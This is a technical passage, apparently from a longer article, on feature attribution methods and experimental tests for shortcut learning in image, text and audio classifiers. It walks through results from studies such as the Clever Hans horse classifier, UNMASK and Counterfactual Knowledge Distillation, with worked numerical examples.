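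The proof constructs such functions for any behaviour and any attribution. Suppose the score should fall with a slope of −2 between x = 0.8 and x = 1.2 and equal 1 at x = 1. The score is then 1.4 at x = 0.8, and a straight line from that point to the reference can end at any value c, giving an attribution of 1 − c. The attribution is 1 if c = 0 and 5 if c = −4, while the score near x = 1 stays the same. With many features, one can let the score depend on a single feature, and linearity reduces the problem to this case.

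The construction needs two assumptions. First, some reference inputs must lie outside the neighbourhood of x that the user is asking about. This is nearly always true when the reference is a black image or a set of training examples. Second, the family of possible classifiers must include functions that have the chosen behaviour near x and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

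Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on any rule that reads a model's behaviour off an attribution. Let the specificity be the rule's lowest probability of being right among models with one behaviour, such as rising, and the sensitivity its lowest probability among models with the other, such as falling. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The limit arises in this example because f and g both have an attribution of 1, so the rule has to treat them alike. If it outputs "rising" with probability q, it is correct for f with probability q and for g with probability 1 − q, so its average accuracy over the two is 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

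### What the theorem leaves standing

This theorem covers only complete and linear attribution methods, and it concerns the worst case over a large family of models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* overstates it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem does not imply that integrated gradients are wrong about any particular network, and if the network is linear, they are right about the direction of every feature.

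The theorem also does not change what the attribution literally means. For both f and g, replacing the input with 0 lowers the score by exactly 1, as the attribution indicates. The error is to read the attribution as a measure of how the score responds to small changes in the input. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that gradients measure this response correctly if the change is small enough.

They also considered averages over models instead of the worst case. For scores of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they state that the attribution at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope at least a quarter of the time. The printed statement lacks a condition, because with n = 2 and a single reference input of 0.8, the signs differ only about 2 percent of the time. If the reference inputs are instead −0.8 and 0.8 with equal probability, so that they average zero,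 the signs differ 31 percent of the time.

To test whether real networks have the same problems as these examples, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and recorded the network's actual response. They then checked whether attributions could be used to predict whether the score would rise or fall and whether the feature had an unusually large effect.

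SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The image test was harsh because each feature was a single pixel, and people usually read a heatmap by regions. It still matters to anyone who takes individual pixel values literally.

### Querying the model directly

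Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model, then running the model on inputs chosen to find out. For instance, to test whether the score depends on a feature, one can give the feature random values within the range of interest and check whether the score ever changes. This test never gives a false positive, because a score that does not depend on the feature stays the same.

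It could miss a response that occurs only in part of the range. The risk depends on how fast the score can change. If a unit change in the feature can alter the score by at most L, a change in score of size ε must build up and die away over a stretch about 2ε/L wide. In a range of width δ, n random queries then find it with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40 percent chance of finding the change, and five queries have a 92 percent chance. If the change peaks at the edge of the range, only half of the stretch where a query can detect it lies inside the range, so it takes eleven queries to reach a 90 percent chance.

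When features act together, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark, with the same values of L, ε and δ, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries give a sensitivity of over 90 percent. This kind of search therefore works for a few suspected pixels but not for a whole photograph.

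## Confirming that a real classifier relies on a suspected input

An attribution map can suggest which feature a classifier depends on, and an experiment can then test the suggestion. The investigator states what the feature is and which label it should favour, edits inputs so that as little else as possible changes, and measures how the predictions move over many examples. For n examples, the average effect is

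effect = (1/n) Σⱼ [p(edited xⱼ) − p(xⱼ)]

where p is the probability of the label that the feature should favour. A map that narrows the search to one corner of a photograph leaves few enough candidates to test directly. Grimm and colleagues had such a test for their tank classifier, which failed on images of tanks without clouds.

Inserting a feature and removing it can give different results, so both are worth trying. In the three-word classifier, removing "excellent" from a review that also contains "superb" leaves the score unchanged, while inserting it into a review that contains only "dull" raises the score from −2 to 1. A control edit, such as a neutral patch of the same size, helps rule out missingness bias.

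### The horse classifier and the source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, an image classifier of an older, non-neural kind trained on the PASCAL VOC photographs. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag in the corner naming the picture's source. As with the tanks and clouds, good accuracy on test photographs from the same collection does not show whether a classifier uses the tag.

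Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he had learned to read his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he did not see a face. Hiding the face was a removal test because it took away the input he relied on.

Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps one by one, and the map of a horse photograph without a tag gives no hint of the problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore grouped the maps with a method called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a common form of it:

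1. Compute a map hᵢ for each image by layer-wise relevance propagation, and usually shrink it.
2. Calculate the similarity of each pair of neighbouring maps, Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / (2σ²)), and set the similarity of all other pairs to 0.
3. Form the matrix L = I − D⁻¹S, where D is a diagonal matrix with the row sums of S, and find the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.
4. Use each map's entries in those eigenvectors as its coordinates, and group maps with similar coordinates.

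With σ = 1, two maps have a similarity of 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. If the maps form two connected sets with no similarity between them, L has two independent eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero. Both eigenvectors are constant within each set, so all the maps in a set get the same coordinates and are easy to group.

For the horse photographs, the grouping revealed four strategies. The classifier responded to the horse and rider in some photographs, to hurdles and other riding equipment in others, and to the source tag in two further groups, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones. Someone still had to look at each group to recognise what its photographs had in common.

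Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer labelled it "horse". When they inserted the tag into a photograph of a car, the label changed from "car" to "horse". The insertion is stronger evidence, because clumsy editing might remove the label "horse" but would be unlikely to produce it. These examples establish that the classifier can depend on the tag, but measuring how often it does requires making the same edits to many photographs.

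### Averaging maps by image segment

The source tag probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares maps position by position, and the tag ends up in different places in upright and wide photographs. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, expect a watermark that moves around to split into several groups in the same way. They therefore average attributions by what a region shows. A segmentation model outlines named parts of each image, such as "mane" or "watermark", and each segment with Z pixels gets the value

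ā = (1/Z) Σ A(x, y)

where the sum runs over the segment's pixels and A is the attribution map. A Segment Attribution Table lists the absolute value of ā for every segment, and the tables of many images can then be averaged.

Hinns and Martens put a watermark in a random corner of zebra photographs in a dataset of horses and zebras. In one combined table, the watermark had an average attribution of 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves.

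The averaging method affects how rare shortcuts rank. Suppose the watermark appears in 20 of 100 images and the mane in 90. If each average covers only the images that contain the segment, the watermark ranks first. If missing segments count as zero, the watermark's average falls to 0.0027, below the mane's 0.0046. Hinns and Martens define both versions and report how many images contain each segment.

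They also used photographs of six actions, each tied to one environment in the training data, such as climbing on a rock wall. They trained one network on these data and another on a mixture that included photographs from other environments. For climbing, diving and fishing, the second network's maps gave more weight to the person and generally less to rock and water. But across the two networks and these three actions, the person was the most influential segment in only one of the six cases.

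These comparisons fit the expected shortcuts, but averaging does not remove false alarms, such as the maps in Adebayo and colleagues' tests that marked a tag the classifier ignored. The comparisons also cover only the segments chosen in advance, so they cannot reveal a shortcut that involves an unlisted segment. In their experiment with ordinary ImageNet classes, Hinns and Martens chose twelve segments per class, starting from suggestions by ChatGPT.

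### Several shortcut groups in one classifier

One average over a dataset can also hide shortcuts that affect different images in different places. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, address this by comparing three networks on every image:

- the network under examination
- a reference network that learned the same task from data roughly balanced for a suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex
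- a network trained to predict that attribute

They divide each network's attribution map into a grid and rank the cells. Their shortcut score is the correlation between the examined network's ranks and the attribute network's ranks after removing what the reference network's ranks can predict. If r_EA, r_ER and r_AR are the ordinary correlations between the examined (E), attribute (A) and reference (R) networks, the score equals

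(r_EA − r_ER·r_AR) / √((1 − r_ER²)(1 − r_AR²))

Suppose r_EA = 0.48, r_ER = 0.8 and r_AR = 0.6. The examined and attribute maps overlap considerably, but the score is 0 because the reference map accounts for all of the overlap (0.8 · 0.6 = 0.48). A second score swaps the roles of the reference and attribute networks to measure agreement on the task itself.

Splitting each score into one contribution per cell gives every image a shortcut map and a task map. Achara and colleagues grouped these pairs of maps for five datasets, including images of faces, chest X-rays, skin lesions, and birds on land or water backgrounds. They found several groups per dataset, with different error rates, so an auditor can start with the groups where the classifier fails most often.

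Masking or suppressing the task regions marked by the maps substantially lowered accuracy. This is evidence that the classifiers depend on those regions, although masking can introduce missingness bias. Suppressing the marked shortcut regions while amplifying the task regions generally reduced performance differences between subgroups, but this changes two things at once, so it is weaker evidence about the shortcut regions alone. A cell can also get a positive contribution because both networks rank it unexpectedly low, so a bright cell in a shortcut map is not necessarily important to the classifier. The method also requires labels for the suspected attribute, so it is better suited to checking for a suspected shortcut than to finding an unforeseen one.

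### Screening a cue in text

Changing one feature of a text and nothing else is difficult, because removing a word can change the correct label. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combines a statistical screening test with rewritten texts. Its main task is natural language inference, in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa, both transformers, but the tests use only predictions, so they would work equally well on a bag-of-words classifier.

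The language model GPT-4o read unlabelled examples and proposed 625 surface patterns, each written as a short program that outputs true or false. One pattern checks whether the hypothesis contains a negation word such as "not" or "never". Ravuru and Srivastava removed faulty and duplicate patterns, tested the rest for correlation with a label, repeated the test on held-out examples and selected ten. In the held-out examples, 53 percent of the hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions, compared with about a third of all examples.

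That correlation describes the data and not the classifier. To screen the classifier, they select examples in which the cue is present but the true label is not the one it suggests. They then check whether the classifier predicts the suggested label more often than it does without the cue. Suppose it predicts "contradiction" for 60 of 200 such texts with a negation word and for 20 of 200 without one. The shares are p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.1, and the pooled share is p̄ = 80/400 = 0.2. The test statistic is

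z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) = 0.2 / √(0.16 · 0.01) = 0.2 / 0.04 = 5

Ravuru and Srivastava required significance at the 0.01 level, which corresponds to a z of about 2.33, so this cue would pass easily. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for a z of 5, but the two sets of texts may differ in more than negation. Imagine a classifier that ignores negation and predicts "contradiction" for 40 percent of short hypotheses and no long ones:

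| Texts | Short | Long | Predicted "contradiction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a negation word | 150 | 50 | 60 |
| Without a negation word | 50 | 150 | 20 |

The counts and the z-value are the same as before, even though adding or removing a negation word would not change any prediction. A larger sample would not help, because it would only increase z.

### Rewriting texts to remove the cue

The second test therefore compares each text with an edited version of itself. GPT-4o rewrites the text to remove the cue while keeping its label. The cue's program then checks that the cue is gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label still applies. The researchers count a cue as confirmed if removing it lowers the average probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points and the drop is significant at the 0.01 level in a paired t-test.

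All ten cues had passed the screening test on both classifiers, but the rewritten texts confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Five of the ten show the range of results. The odds ratio divides the odds of the label when the cue is present by the odds when it is absent:

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Average change in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | both |
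| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | neither |

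The cue with the strongest correlation in the data was the only one that the test did not confirm for either classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a high odds ratio does not guarantee reliance. That is true in general, but the test doesn't settle whether either classifier relies on this cue. Although the average change of −7.4 points was larger than for some confirmed cues, the test had only 27 pairs of texts for this cue and, by their estimate, only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

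Some edits may also change the correct label. A person who checked 50 of the edited inference texts found that five no longer clearly had their original label. If a tenth of the edits for some cue turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the probability of "contradiction" correctly fell by 80 points on those, the average would fall by 8 points even if the classifier used no shortcut. Label changes probably don't explain the effects of the three cues confirmed only for BERT, because RoBERTa's probabilities moved by less than 3 points on the same edited texts, but they could inflate other effects. The rewriting also often removes several cues at once, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat each measured effect as an upper limit on what one cue contributes.

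On film reviews, the method confirmed none of the 13 groups of sentiment words that it could test, and the average changes were less than 1 point. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result because such words are legitimate evidence for the label. One of their explanations is that the classifiers have learned to ignore these words, but the result does not show this, because the edited review has to stay positive and so must still contain some other praise. The three-word classifier would give the same result if someone replaced "excellent" with "superb", although only praise can make its score positive.

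A confirmed dependence is not necessarily a shortcut. In a test on toxic online comments, removing derogatory words such as "idiot" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points, the largest effect of any cue. Insults are reasonable evidence of toxicity, so a person has to judge whether relying on them is a fault.

### Recordings with and without a correlated sound

Some researchers compare natural examples with and without the suspected feature instead of editing inputs. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained sound classifiers on recordings in which one class always came with a second sound, such as applause with laughter. They masked short stretches of each recording to find which ones most affected the output, had six audio-language models describe these stretches, and kept the descriptions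 that recurred across recordings and models.

To find out which shortcuts the classifiers had learned, they tested them on recordings with and without the second sound. They also trained classifiers on recordings without it. The figures are recall, averaged over the target class and all other classes together:

| Target and second sound | Trained with it, tested with it | Trained with it, tested without it | Trained without it, tested with it | Trained without it, tested without it |
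|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |

For the first four pairs, the classifiers trained with the second sound did significantly worse without it. The recurring descriptions included three of these shortcuts, which were laughter, male speech and speaking. For the fourth, wind in the bird recordings, they included only "continuous sound". They did not include a clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned that shortcut.

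Bolaños and colleagues say that this comparison isolates the effect of the second sound, but the target recordings with and without it are different recordings. The last two columns help to estimate how much this matters. The classifier trained without wind also did better by 0.083 on the bird recordings with wind, so nearly half of the other classifier's fall of 0.176 may be because the recordings without wind are harder. For applause, the classifier trained without laughter did worse when laughter was present, so the other classifier's fall of 0.075 probably understates its reliance on laughter. Adding and removing laughter in the same recordings would avoid this problem.

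### When the cause is missing from the input

A classifier can also make a mistake because a feature is absent. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows, after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training photographs of sheep. The test photographs had no square, and the network often labelled sheep as cows. For one such photograph, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep and could not show the missing square. Adding a red square to the corner would be a good test, but an investigator would have to suspect the square first.

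Bacha and George therefore looked for the cause in the training images. For a training image and a test image, they computed the gradient of each one's loss with respect to the network's weights and measured the angle between the two gradients:

S = cos(g_train, g_test)

A small training step that lowers the loss on the training image should also lower the loss on the test image if S is positive, and raise it if S is negative. Calculating how S responds to each pixel of the training image gives a map of that image. For the mislabelled sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and in their maps S responded more strongly to the square than to the animal.

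A linear formula with two features illustrates the idea. Suppose the second feature is 0 in every training example except (0, c), whose correct output is c. For a new input (0, t), the fitted formula gives tc²/(c² + λ), where λ is a penalty that keeps the weights small. With c = 2, t = 3 and λ = 1, the result is 2.4. All of it comes from the second feature of that one training example, because the other examples contain no information about this feature.

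In a larger test, Bacha and George added a coloured square to between 0 and 100 percent of the dog images in a training set of dogs, ships and cars. As the share rose, the network mislabelled more ships that had the square, and the maps of the training images placed more of their strongest pixels on it. The network still recognised dogs without the square until nearly all the training dogs had one. The maps in this test were used to explain the labels of ships that had the square, so a map of the test image might have revealed it too. The sheep example is therefore the main evidence for the harder case, where the feature is absent. Pasting the red square into the mislabelled photographs and checking whether the label returns to "sheep" would directly test whether its absence caused the errors.

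### Correcting a shortcut and the labels it takes

Once an investigator has confirmed a shortcut, the next step may be to remove it. Delzer and Bender compared five methods for doing so in image classifiers, on synthetic and real data. They deliberately made the conditions hard, with little data and a shortcut that matched the label almost perfectly in both the training and the validation images. Four of the methods need group labels, which record both an image's class and whether it has the misleading feature:

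| Method | What it does | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) | retrains the last layer on equally large groups | group labels |
| Group DRO | trains hardest on the groups with the highest loss | group labels |
| P-ClArC | removes the feature's direction from an inner layer | group labels for some images |
| RR-ClArC | penalises sensitivity to that direction | group labels for some images |
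| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | adds altered images to the training data | a teacher's label for each altered image |

CFKD uses a generator to alter each image slightly until the classifier's label changes. In one example, the generator made a watermark on a face more visible, and the label changed from "not smiling" to "smiling" although the mouth stayed the same. A teacher, ideally a human expert, sees that the person is still not smiling, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The image is also evidence that the classifier relies on the watermark, because the label changed along with it.

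The methods based on explanations (CFKD and the two versions of ClArC) generally did better than DFR and Group DRO, and CFKD improved performance most consistently. Bender helped to develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful. CFKD's advantage also depends on the teacher that judges the altered images. In large experiments, an unbiased model can replace the human expert in this role, but an investigator with a faulty classifier usually has no such model and would need a person.

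Delzer and Bender also tested whether SpRAy could supply the missing group labels. It worked poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small. Small groups cause trouble even when their labels are correct. Suppose a dataset has 500 photographs of horses and 500 of cars, and a tag appears on 490 of the horse photographs and 10 of the car photographs. DFR can then use only 10 photographs from each of the four groups, or 40 in total. If a fifth of the dataset is set aside for validation, each of the two small groups has about two photographs in the validation set, so the accuracy measured for that group can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. Delzer and Bender found that having so few validation examples from small groups made the choice of model and settings unreliable.

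For text, the programs from UNMASK can replace some of the manual labelling, because they can check every training example for a cue. Ravuru and Srivastava used the programs to form groups for DFR on the toxic comments. BERT's accuracy on its worst group, defined by the label and the identity a comment mentions, rose from 59.0 to 71.8 percent. Earlier researchers had reported about the same accuracy, 70.1 percent, with hand-made labels. DFR did not help with natural language inference, but a different method raised accuracy there by 12.6 points on a test set designed to expose reliance on shared words. The programs can only detect patterns that a simple rule can describe, so they would miss a shortcut based on topic or style.
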